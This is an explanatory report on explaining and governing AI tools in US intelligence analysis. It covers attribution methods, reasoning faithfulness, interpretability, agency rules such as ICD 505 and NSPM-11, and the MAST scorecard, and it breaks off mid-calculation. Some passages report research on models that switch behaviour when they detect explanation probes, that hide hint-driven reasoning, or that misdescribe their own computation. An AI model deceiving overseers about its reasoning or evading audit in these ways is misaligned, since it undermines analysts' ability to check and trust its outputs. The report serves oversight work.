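Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out a widely cited standard for NIST in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). McMahon wants US agencies to build these principles into their tools:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
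3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The principle of explanation accuracy requires an explanation to reflect faithfully how the system reached its output, whether or not that output is correct. If software flagged the pumps because of a mistranslated name, it could report that reason accurately even though the flag was wrong. Making an explanation more accurate can also make it less meaningful to its reader. A complete record of the millions of calculations behind the score would be accurate, but no analyst could use it.

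The requirement to recognise knowledge limits covers two situations. The container may have come from a port whose paperwork looks nothing like the records the developers used, in which case the software should report that it cannot assess the shipment. Or the paperwork may be familiar but the evidence too weak to support a conclusion. Many models produce a score for any input in the right format, so developers have to add a way to detect unfamiliar cases. Without one, the analyst might see a score of 80 that means very little but looks the same on the screen as an 80 based on thousands of similar shipments.

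Top-down principles like these are difficult to put into practice, according to *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for AI Trust Engineering* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024). Dorton and Stanley, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, offer developers a list of questions to explore about how a tool will gain or lose its users' trust.

### Feature attribution

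Feature attribution divides a model's score among the details of the input. One common method is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose the shipping model uses only two details, and gives these scores:

| Newly founded buyer | Indirect route | Score |
|---|---|---|
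| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 |

SHAP starts from the ordinary container, which scores 10, and adds the suspicious details in every possible order. The new buyer raises the score by 10 points if it is added first, from 10 to 20, and by 50 if it is added second, from 30 to 80, so its average contribution is 30 points. The indirect route adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 40. Together, the two contributions equal the 70-point difference between the scores of the ordinary container and the pumps.

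The pumps would have scored 20 if they had travelled directly, but an analyst who saw "route: 40 points" might conclude that they would have scored 40. Most of the suspicion comes from the combination of a new buyer and an indirect route, and SHAP has divided that shared effect between the two factors.

The result also depends on which containers the software uses for comparison. If it compared the pumps with other containers on the same indirect route, it would start from 30 instead of 10 and assign all 50 remaining points to the new buyer and none to the route. Both charts would be arithmetically correct, but the first would lead the analyst to investigate the route and the second to investigate the buyer.

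Real systems use many more details. Thirty yes-or-no details have more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations or uses a mathematical shortcut. Some combinations may describe impossible shipments, and the model's scores for those may be meaningless.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the container's shipping record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the original. The formula approximates how the model scores records similar to this one. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs on the same record can give different explanations.

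Someone who controls the model can also exploit those artificial copies. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that used race to judge real records but switched to harmless criteria when they detected artificial ones, so the explanations concealed the role of race. An agency that buys a model from an outside supplier therefore can't treat a clean attribution chart as proof that the model uses acceptable criteria.

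Even a faithful attribution describes only the model. If customs officers used to search new firms more often than old ones, they would have found more contraband in new firms' containers. A model trained on those searches could learn to suspect every new firm. SHAP would correctly show that the buyer's age raised the score, but the analyst would have to know about the old searches to see the problem.

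### Image heat maps

If the port X-rays the container, a second model might examine the image and produce a heat map, which colors the areas that most affected its decision. One way to make the map is to calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. The analyst can then see whether the model responded to a dense object among the pumps or to a label in the corner of the scan.

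Some heat maps look convincing but don't depend much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing what image models had learned with random numbers, which should completely change a faithful map. With some methods the maps barely changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Other methods passed, so an agency can use the same test to choose between methods.

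A saliency map that passes testing still shows only which parts of the image the model was sensitive to. If one pump is highlighted, the analyst can't tell from the map whether the model responded to a hidden gyroscope or to an unusual valve.

### Retrieved sources and citations

Many systems that use a language model to answer questions first search a collection for relevant passages, then give the model those passages with the question. The model writes an answer that cites them. If the analyst asks why the buyer is suspicious, she might get a short paragraph with links to a company register and two news articles. She can open the links and judge the evidence without knowing anything about the model.

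Citing sources is the most useful kind of explanation for much intelligence work, because analysts already know how to assess sources. They still have to read the sources, because a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as the PwC tests showed. Citations show where the analyst can check a claim, which may differ from where the model got it. A model can produce a statement from patterns in its training data and attach a passage that happens to agree. If a planted story about the buyer in the training data influenced the statement, the citation would not reveal it.

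The search can also mislead the analyst by leaving out relevant reports. If the collection holds a report that clears the buyer, but the search ranks it eleventh and returns only the top ten results, the answer may accurately reflect every source it cites and still be wrong. A record of the query and the items the search rejected would help the analyst find the missing report.

### A language model's written reasoning

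Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, in text that looks like an analyst's working notes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether this text is an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion.

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an analyst can't take detail as a sign of honesty.

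An analyst could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the file on the pumps includes a colleague's note that the buyer is "probably a front company". A model might base its answer on the note but write four paragraphs about the route and the price. The analyst would think she had independent support for her colleague's suspicion when the model had only restated it.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, varied the Anthropic experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by using hints too complicated to exploit without working through them in writing. The models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. A model may not need written steps to give a short verdict on a container, but it probably would for a long calculation about the container's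 possible routes.

These experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and the percentages may differ for current ones, but the method remains useful. An analyst who suspects that the colleague's note drove the answer can remove the note and ask again several times. If the answer consistently changes, the note mattered, whatever the written reasoning contained.

### Inspecting what happens inside the model

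Researchers can also compare a model's account with its internal activity. A language model encodes information as long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers, called internal representations, correspond to concepts such as a place or a person's name.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable model to imitate Haiku's calculations, using features that each tended to respond to one concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then changed those features in Haiku to see whether its answer changed as they expected.

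Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a step that represented Texas before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

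The same work found that the model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Its explanation matched what people usually write about addition rather than the calculation it had performed.

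They also found features relevant to NIST's requirement about knowledge limits. The model tended to decline questions about people by default, but features that responded to familiar names suppressed this tendency. The model sometimes invented an answer when it recognised a name but had little information about the person. A monitor built on such features might one day warn an analyst when a model recognises the buyer's name but lacks reliable information about the firm.

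Agencies can't yet depend on that kind of warning. The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation captured part of the model's activity. The prompts were short, whereas a shipping file may run to hundreds of pages. Like the search for trojans, inspection also requires access to a model's internals.

### McMahon's criteria for a generative tool

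McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst who wrote his paper while at Harvard's Belfer Center, works out what a generative AI tool would have to provide for an analyst to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards. One standard requires her to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and the other requires her to consider alternatives.

McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarised this as "drove evasively" would replace the facts with an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to give the facts first, with citations and with quotation marks around any exact wording. It could then suggest that the suspect was trying to detect surveillance, if it cited a source describing such behaviour. If a new report showed that someone else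 had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion.

To address alternatives, the tool must offer a plausible second explanation, state the assumptions behind it and show why it is weaker. For the pumps, it might suggest that the buyer is an ordinary new business using a cheap route, and then identify the evidence against this.

McMahon did not test whether any tool could do all this, though he thought it might be possible. His demands for citations and exact quotations are the easiest to check. His demand for stated assumptions is harder to check, because a language model can list sensible assumptions that played no part in producing its answer. The list would still help the analyst examine the argument, but she shouldn't treat it as a record of the model's reasoning.

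He also proposes new wording for ICD 203 that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This is a sensible division of responsibility, because it doesn't require analysts to explain the inside of a model that nobody fully understands. But it covers only generative tools that inform judgements, not the software that sorts data beforehand. McMahon acknowledges that an analyst may not know when AI has processed the material she receives. If the container reached her on a list that didn't mention the software, she would have no reason to ask about its weaknesses.

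### What US analysts and developers report

McMahon argues that analysts who can't understand and explain how a tool reached its results are unlikely to trust it or keep using it. He cites a 2021 article by Kathleen Vogel and three co-authors on AI's effects on intelligence analysis. The article discusses the transparency of algorithms alongside collaboration, accountability and management.

Since 2014, Vogel has studied the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which is funded by the intelligence community. She has interviewed its developers, analysts and officials, many of whom work for the NSA or other agencies. In *Big Data, AI, Platforms, and the Future of the U.S. Intelligence Workforce*, Vogel (2021) recounts that practitioners told her of painful experiences with technology that managers imposed on them. Senior officials had sometimes chosen a tool without considering what analysts wanted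 or could use. Some analysts then avoided new tools, even ones that might have helped them.

These accounts suggest that a better explanation on the screen would solve only part of the problem. An analyst may understand why the software flagged the pumps and still reject it because it takes too long to use or doesn't suit the way her office works. However, Vogel describes the accounts as personal anecdotes and notes that few thorough studies exist. The laboratory also supported her research and reviewed her publications before release, although she considered its reviewers fair. In a chapter she later wrote for *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, Vogel (2026) still argues that agencies need to consider these human factors before they design and deploy AI.

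For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals about real incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. In a further analysis of the same interviews, Dorton examined how people other than the user affected that trust. For example, an analyst might accept the shipping software because a respected colleague uses it, even if she has seen no explanation.

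But trust is an imperfect measure of understanding. An analyst can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and interviews about past incidents can't show whether her judgment was right unless someone knows the correct answers. Questionnaires about explanations have a similar weakness. Hoffman and colleagues developed one to measure how well users feel they understand a system, and they hold that researchers must measure actual understanding separately. Users could give a high satisfaction score to a clear but false explanation of the flag.

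### British evidence on decision-makers

The fullest public study of the people who receive AI-derived intelligence is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for UK ministers, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it to find out how analysts should present such intelligence.

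Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on results from a fictional but technically plausible classification system, and the researchers observed what information the officials asked for before they would act.

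The officials examined the AI-derived material much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them wanted strong assurance about the system's performance and integrity. A minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the models and where agencies had used the system before. Several wanted a formal scheme for approving models. One said it would be impossible to make a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert.

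Without that assurance, they treated AI-derived intelligence as a reason to investigate, but not as enough to justify high-stakes action. They trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes, and they wanted support from sources a person could interpret. In the shipping case, officials with these views might use the flag to justify collecting more intelligence on the buyer, but would want a human source or an intercepted message before asking anyone to board the ship.

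That is a reasonable way to treat an unproven system, as long as the supporting evidence is independent. If the human source had only heard about the software's warning, the source's report would not corroborate it.

The exercise also showed the danger of giving everyone the same technical information. Officials who understood AI led the discussion, and those who didn't were left out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to decide with any confidence. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose layered disclosure. The main assessment would remain readable to people without technical knowledge, and a technical annex on the system's performance and limits would be available on request. Officials could also attend a short expert briefing before an important decision.

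Most participants thought that, in a final assessment, analysts would usually need to state only that they had used AI. Even that may be unnecessary if the software played a minor part, such as checking one source against another. One interviewee warned that too much detail about a tool could lead decision-makers to give its results extra weight. The researchers want official guidance on when to mention AI and a national programme to accredit AI systems.

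The study gives good reasons for tailoring explanations to their readers, but it is weaker evidence of how officials would behave in a real crisis. It involved one scenario and 16 people who knew researchers were watching them. US officials also work under different standards and institutions. Hughes and colleagues expect decision-makers to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and they may be right, but familiarity wouldn't make the systems more reliable.

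Their proposal also depends on analysts simplifying the technical evidence correctly. Analysts would start with measures such as error rates and details of the training data, reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and combine those into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would help them word the final assessment. A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide an important exception. If the shipping software performs well overall but its developers never tested it on records from the port that sent the pumps, the decision-maker needs to see this in the main text, because someone who doesn't know about the gap has no reason to ask for the annex.

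## What do law and policy require of the agencies?

US law requires the intelligence agencies to test their AI systems and track how well they perform. Policy adds that analysts remain responsible for any conclusion they reach with AI's help. None of the main public rules sets a minimum accuracy or a test for whether an explanation is good enough.

The rules differ in legal force. A statute binds the agencies until Congress changes it. A presidential memorandum binds them within the limits of statute, and a later president can cancel it. The director of national intelligence (DNI), who heads ODNI, issues directives that bind the whole IC but must comply with statutes and presidential memoranda. ODNI's ethics guidance is mostly advisory.

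| Instrument | Binding? | Who must act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m, the statute on AI policy | Yes | The DNI and the IC's chief AI officer | Congress |
| Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 | Yes | Mainly agency heads and IC officials | Congress |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes | Agency heads, including the DNI | White House offices |
| Intelligence Community Directive 505 (2025) | Yes | Agency heads and chief AI officers | ODNI and the agencies themselves |
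| Ethics Principles and Framework (2020) | Not by themselves | Staff who build, buy or use AI | The agencies themselves |

### The statute on AI policy

Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code assigns most of its duties to the DNI. According to an unofficial copy on Congress.wiki, the director must set policies for buying, developing and using AI, and review them every year. One stated purpose is to "accelerate and increase" the adoption of AI, so Congress meant the policies to encourage its use as well as control it.

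The director had until 22 December 2024 to set the policies. They must include minimum guidelines for evaluating how models perform, and the statute suggests what the guidelines might cover:

- when to monitor a model, and when to retrain or retire it;
- how to set performance objectives and enforce them in contracts with suppliers;
- how to audit a model, and which documents the auditor should receive;
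- when to test a model for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

These are examples, so the director could issue guidelines that left one out. Minimum documentation for systems from outside suppliers is required, as are standards for documenting synthetic (artificially created) training data.

The statute relies mostly on ODNI's existing guidance to address explainability. The director's policies must be consistent with ODNI's 2020 ethics principles and framework, "or any successor guidance", and the framework calls for explainable methods. ODNI wrote this guidance as advice, but it now limits what the director can put in a binding policy, though ODNI could replace it without asking Congress.

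### What Congress added in December 2025

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 is a division of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

Section 6603 of the act amended the statute on AI policy. The IC's chief AI officer, or another officer the DNI chooses, must now set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks for common uses, and the act names machine translation, object detection and object recognition. These are among the easier uses to score, because testers can often get verified answers. The act does not name summarising reports or drafting assessments, though the officer could add them. The DNI's policies must also apply, as far as possible, to publicly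 available models that agencies run on classified networks.

Section 6602 requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys or builds. Performance includes "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". The section doesn't define these words, set a deadline or require a report on the results, so the congressional committees may have to ask whether the systems work. By contrast, Section 6621 gave the heads of six organisations, including the CIA and the NSA, 270 days to start measuring how successfully they adopt emerging technology, and a year to brief Congress on it.

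The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* is more specific. In the view of the House and Senate committees, tracking performance should at least mean:

- documenting where the training data came from, if that information is readily available;
- testing systems continually, including in real-world conditions;
- setting conditions for retraining a system or taking it out of use;
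- checking after purchase that the system achieves its purpose, where appropriate.

The committees present this as their view, but elsewhere in the same statement they "direct" officials to do things. An agency that ignored the list would have trouble defending itself to the committees, but could argue that it had obeyed the act. The committees also want agencies to try to evaluate a system's training data, labelling methods and weights before adopting it. Access to the weights would help testers look for trojans.

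Section 6602 also requires the IC's chief information officer to identify, by 18 December 2026, AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little modification. Sharing these systems would save money and could spread good documentation, but an agency that borrows a detector would still need to test it on its own data. The officer must also provide model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information, which may help testers see more of the systems that agencies buy.

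Another section restricts an application because of the company that made it, China's DeepSeek. The DNI must write standards that require the application's removal from the IC's national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes.

### The status of the 2024 framework

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. These documents restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing its risks. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

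The 2024 framework is very probably no longer in force. NSPM-11 does not name it, but the framework was NSM-25's companion, so "associated guidance" seems to include it.

It is less clear whether ODNI's interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, is still in force. It has probably lapsed too if ODNI issued it to carry out NSM-25, but it may survive if it rests on the DNI's own authority. ODNI's *AI Ethics* page still listed both documents after President Trump signed NSPM-11, but listing a rescinded document doesn't keep it in force. An agency that wants to rely on the interim guidance should ask ODNI first.

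The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by calling NSM-25 outdated and blaming it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

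### What the 2026 memorandum requires

NSPM-11 requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not designed for. A ship detector that worked only in clear weather could therefore be reliable without being robust.

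The memorandum does not mention explainability. The nearest term is controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system. A manager could do that with error rates alone, without anyone knowing why the system flagged a particular container.

Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presents this provision mainly as protection for troops, but it could also help analysts who depend on commercial models, because their agencies would know when to repeat their tests.

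The memorandum ordered two pieces of work that could fill gaps in the statute. By 3 September 2026, the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. By 3 October, the DNI and the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, were to submit standard AI testing methods to White House officials for review. The statute also requires testing standards but sets no date for them. Some of the new methods may be classified, so a lack of published standards would not prove that officials missed the deadline.

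Agency heads remain accountable for following the memorandum's rules on civil liberties. Like most presidential memoranda, this one gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

### Intelligence Community Directive 505

The most detailed rules are in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505. Avril Haines, then the DNI, signed it on 17 January 2025, about four weeks after the statute's deadline for AI policies. It covers AI that anyone develops, buys or uses for the IC, with three exemptions:

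1. Free public AI is exempt from everything except the risk-management rules, provided that the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as the public, and has not modified it.
2. An agency may try out a product before deciding whether to buy it, as long as it doesn't use the product in its operations.
3. An agency that belongs to a larger department may use the department's AI for work other than intelligence, if the AI is not on IC networks.

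Because the directive exempts free public AI, its rules on auditing and labelling AI output do not apply to a free chatbot that an analyst asks for background on a shipping company. ICD 203, which sets the standards for finished intelligence, still applies to whatever the analyst writes.

**Roles.** The DNI appoints a chief AI officer for the whole IC, who is accountable for carrying out the directive. Each agency has its own chief AI officer, and together they form a council. ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer reports to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year.

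**Documentation.** Once the IC's chief AI officer has chosen a central registry, agencies must record each of their models there. They must track a model's provenance for as long as they use it. They must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". For the shipping software, this should let an inspector trace the flag on the pumps back to the cargo manifest and the translation of the buyer's name. That wording leaves room to argue about how much of the path the agency must preserve.

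**Testing and monitoring.** Before using a system, an agency must decide whether it suits that particular use. Approval to search shipping records would not automatically cover summarising intercepted messages. The agency must then keep testing for unexpected changes in performance, continually or at intervals it chooses. It must also tell users how to report problems and respond to inaccurate outputs. If a planned change to a system could seriously disrupt another agency's work, ODNI should receive at least 30 days' notice.

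Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, but they carry out the audits themselves, and the directive requires only that their own staff be able to verify the results. An agency can waive the minimum risk-management practices but must tell the IC's chief AI officer within three days. Both rules let an agency respond quickly when circumstances change, but they also give it considerable power over how strictly it is checked.

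**Human responsibility.** Staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. They must understand the "appropriate use" of each system they use and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings where appropriate. These rules come close to requiring that AI be understandable, but an analyst can know what a system is for without knowing why it produced a given result.

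**Labelling.** Recipients must be told, for example by a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. The agency can leave the label off to protect operations, sources or security. The rule partly meets McMahon's concern that analysts may not know when AI has processed their material. A bare watermark would be enough for the directive, but a more useful label on the pumps might read, with invented details:

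> Screening software (version 4.2) flagged this shipment on 3 March. An analyst checked the manifest and the company register. Software translated the buyer's name, and no linguist has reviewed the translation.

A reviewer can see from the second and third sentences what a person has checked and what still needs checking, so she could start with the name.

ICD 505 also requires AI systems, when relevant, to help staff follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, which governs how finished intelligence cites its sources. A separate 2024 standard covers how to cite open sources, including AI-generated material.

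**Classification.** If a model could reveal classified data it was exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. Unless other guidance allows a lower marking, a top-secret model's answer about a public register of companies could be top secret, and fewer people would be able to check it.

### What remains of ICD 505

ODNI has made one public amendment to the directive. The original version of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* gave the IC's diversity chief a role in preventing discrimination and unintended bias. The amendment removed that role after President Trump's executive orders of 20 January 2025, but kept the duties on testing, documentation and human responsibility.

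It also kept the references to NSM-25 and the 2024 framework. ICD 505 requires the IC's chief AI officer to build a risk-management framework that includes, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in those two documents, and it requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI in line with them. If NSPM-11 cancelled both documents, these parts of the directive rely on rules that no longer exist.

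Agencies should probably keep following ICD 505's registry, audit and labelling rules until ODNI revises the directive, because those rules do not depend on NSM-25. A lawyer could argue that ICD 505 is itself "associated guidance", since one of its stated aims is to advance NSM-25, but that reading seems weaker. The directive also cites the National Security Act and the statute on AI policy as its authority. Under NSPM-11, agencies must update their policies once new guidance arrives, which implies that existing policies remain in place.

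### The 2020 Principles and Framework

ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commit the agencies to obey the law, be transparent and accountable, reduce bias, apply human judgement, make AI secure and reliable, and draw on outside research. The principles are "general norms" for applying existing law and policy and do not override either.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) turns these principles into questions for people who build, buy or use AI. It is a different document from the 2024 national security framework, although both are often called the "AI Framework".

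The ethics framework is unusually firm on testing. It requires agencies to test every system for accuracy before deployment, in conditions that control for foreseeable risks. It also calls for agencies to consider which measure suits the task, what level of performance they require, and how false alarms and misses would affect the mission. Ish and colleagues want agencies to settle much the same questions before anyone builds a system. Under the framework, agencies also consider whether an auditor could tell which version was running at a given moment, and how much performance may drift before someone acts.

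It calls for understandable methods "to the extent practicable", so that users, overseers and, where appropriate, the public can see how and why an AI system produced its output. It warns that a system can get the right result using inappropriate criteria. One of its questions is how staff would answer a reader of intelligence who asks, "How do you know this?" For the pumps, staff could point to the manifest and the buyer's registration.

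Its questions on human judgement cover where in the process a person must take part, who is accountable, and what that person needs to know to judge the system's accuracy. They also cover whether adding an accountable person could introduce new biases. For example, a reviewer who already suspects the buyer may believe the software's warning too readily.

ODNI says the framework is "not a checklist". Ben Huebner, then ODNI's civil liberties chief, called it a tool for a consistent approach that "doesn't answer every question", according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). According to the framework, some of its ideas will not apply in every case. AI in the IC ranges from routine office tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and how much humans are involved should depend on the risk. A fixed list might impose unnecessary requirements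 on a tool that schedules meetings and still miss the main danger in one that assesses an adversary's plans.

The drawback is that two offices could answer the framework's questions very differently and both claim to have followed it. One might require its shipping software to find 95 per cent of suspicious containers, and the other 60 per cent. ICD 505 requires civil liberties and privacy safeguards that include following this guidance, but it is hard to prove that someone has not followed a set of questions.

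### The bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may change the rules again. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, when it was not yet law. The bill has sections on analytic standards for all-source intelligence products, AI policies for the IC, reports on new uses of AI, and the labelling of AI outputs in targeting. Another section would prohibit certain AI models on IC systems.

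Another provision would abolish the post of IC chief data officer, who sets the minimum standards for documenting AI training data under ICD 505. The DNI would still have a statutory duty to set standards for synthetic and other artificially completed data, but ODNI would need to give someone else the wider task of setting documentation standards for training data.

### What the rules leave undefined

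None of these instruments sets a numerical threshold for reliability, which leaves others to decide how many errors are acceptable. The statute calls for testing in proportion to risk, NSPM-11 for systems that perform "as required", and ICD 505 for "necessary performance".

Base rates and the consequences of a miss vary so much between tasks that there is good reason not to set one threshold for every system. But the rules could require each agency to write down its threshold before testing, give its reasons and name the official who approved it. The ethics framework calls for some of this information. A binding rule would make it harder for an agency to lower its threshold after a disappointing result.

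The rules are even vaguer about explanations. They don't require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful, or whether it helps an analyst catch mistakes. A fluent but unfaithful explanation might therefore satisfy an agency. An analyst may have the right under ICD 505 to reject a finding but lack the information to know that she should.

The labelling rule has a similar gap, because ICD 505 does not define "substantially influenced". A summary written by AI clearly needs a label, but it is less clear whether an analyst's own summary needs one if software chose which reports she read.

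## How can analytic standards be built into the design of a system?

ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, but developers who want software to do the same must decide what it should show on screen. Since 2019, researchers and officials have tried to turn the directive's nine standards first into a scorecard for AI systems and later into a method for designing them.

### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

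The scorecard grew out of a 2019 exchange programme between government and industry, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) proposed holding machine output to the same standards as human analysis. It also sketched a product label for AI, modelled on food labels, that could list figures such as a system's completeness and its scores on a standard test.

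Three members of that group, from the Air Force, DHS and the Defense Intelligence Agency, then produced the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) present it in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* as their own view, not as official policy. A rater scores the system on each of the nine standards as 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent). A system gets a 3 if it meets the standard and a 0 if it provides none of the information the standard requires. The criteria come from a form that DHS uses to grade human analysts' work.

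For example, a summariser could earn a score of 2 for distinguishing evidence from judgement if it states how many reports it used and links to them. It would also need documents describing its training data, the type of model and its intended use.

Blasch and colleagues assign three of the standards to transparency and six to explainability. They don't give reasons for the division, and some standards could belong to either group. They also scored three existing tools, using earlier published user tests, and call the scores notional. The table shows two of these tools. ACT links chat messages to moving objects in video, and WATCHMAN searches and combines documents, social media and imagery.

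| Standard | Group | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Transparency | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Explainability | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing evidence from judgement | Explainability | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Transparency | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance to the customer | Explainability | 2 | 3 |
| Logical argument | Explainability | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency with earlier judgements | Explainability | 2 | 3 |
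| Accuracy | Transparency | 3 | 2 |
| Visual information | Explainability | 2 | 3 |
| Total out of 27 | | 17 | 25 |

ACT scores 0 on alternatives, but Blasch and colleagues consider it good enough for real-time reporting, when there is little time to offer options. The third tool, MIDAT, also scores poorly on alternatives, which they say might prevent its deployment, depending on the user and the setting. They let the user decide what score is acceptable.

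### Scoring a language-model summariser

Suppose an agency has a summariser built on a current language model. An analyst gives it 40 reports on the Sylvanian firm that bought the industrial pumps, and the summary includes this sentence:

> The buyer, which was founded in March, is likely a front company for the missile programme (reports 4, 12 and 31).

The scores below are illustrative and cover four of the nine standards.

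| Standard | Score | Reason | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 1 | It cites reports but doesn't describe their quality | Show each source's access, date and record beside the exact passage, and group copies of the same story |
| Uncertainty | 1 | It uses the word "likely" without giving a basis | Calibrate the system on checked summaries and make it state what is uncertain and why |
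| Distinguishing evidence from judgement | 0 | One sentence mixes a recorded date with an inference | Put reported facts and the model's inferences in separate, labelled fields |
| Analysis of alternatives | 0 | It offers only one explanation | Add a second step that builds the best competing explanation from the same reports |

After these changes, the output might read:

> **Reported:** The company register gives the buyer's founding date as March (report 4). A partner agency calls the buyer a front company but does not name its source (report 12). Report 31 repeats report 12.<br>
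> **Inferred by the system:** The buyer may be a front company. This inference rests mainly on report 12.<br>
> **Alternative:** The buyer may be an ordinary new business. None of the 40 reports identifies its owners, and an ownership record would help decide between the two explanations.

The analyst can now see that the original three citations contained only one accusation. The system has also replaced "likely" with "may be", because nobody has tested how often its inferences of this kind are correct. ICD 203 discourages vague wording in a finished assessment, so the analyst would have to supply the probability herself.

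Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to improve. One inexpensive method is to run the model several times and keep only what it repeats. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI for cyber threat intelligence, runs each of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 three times on every input and keeps an item only if it appears in at least two of the three runs.

To see why this can help, suppose that a particular false claim has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any one run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it appears in at least two of three is:

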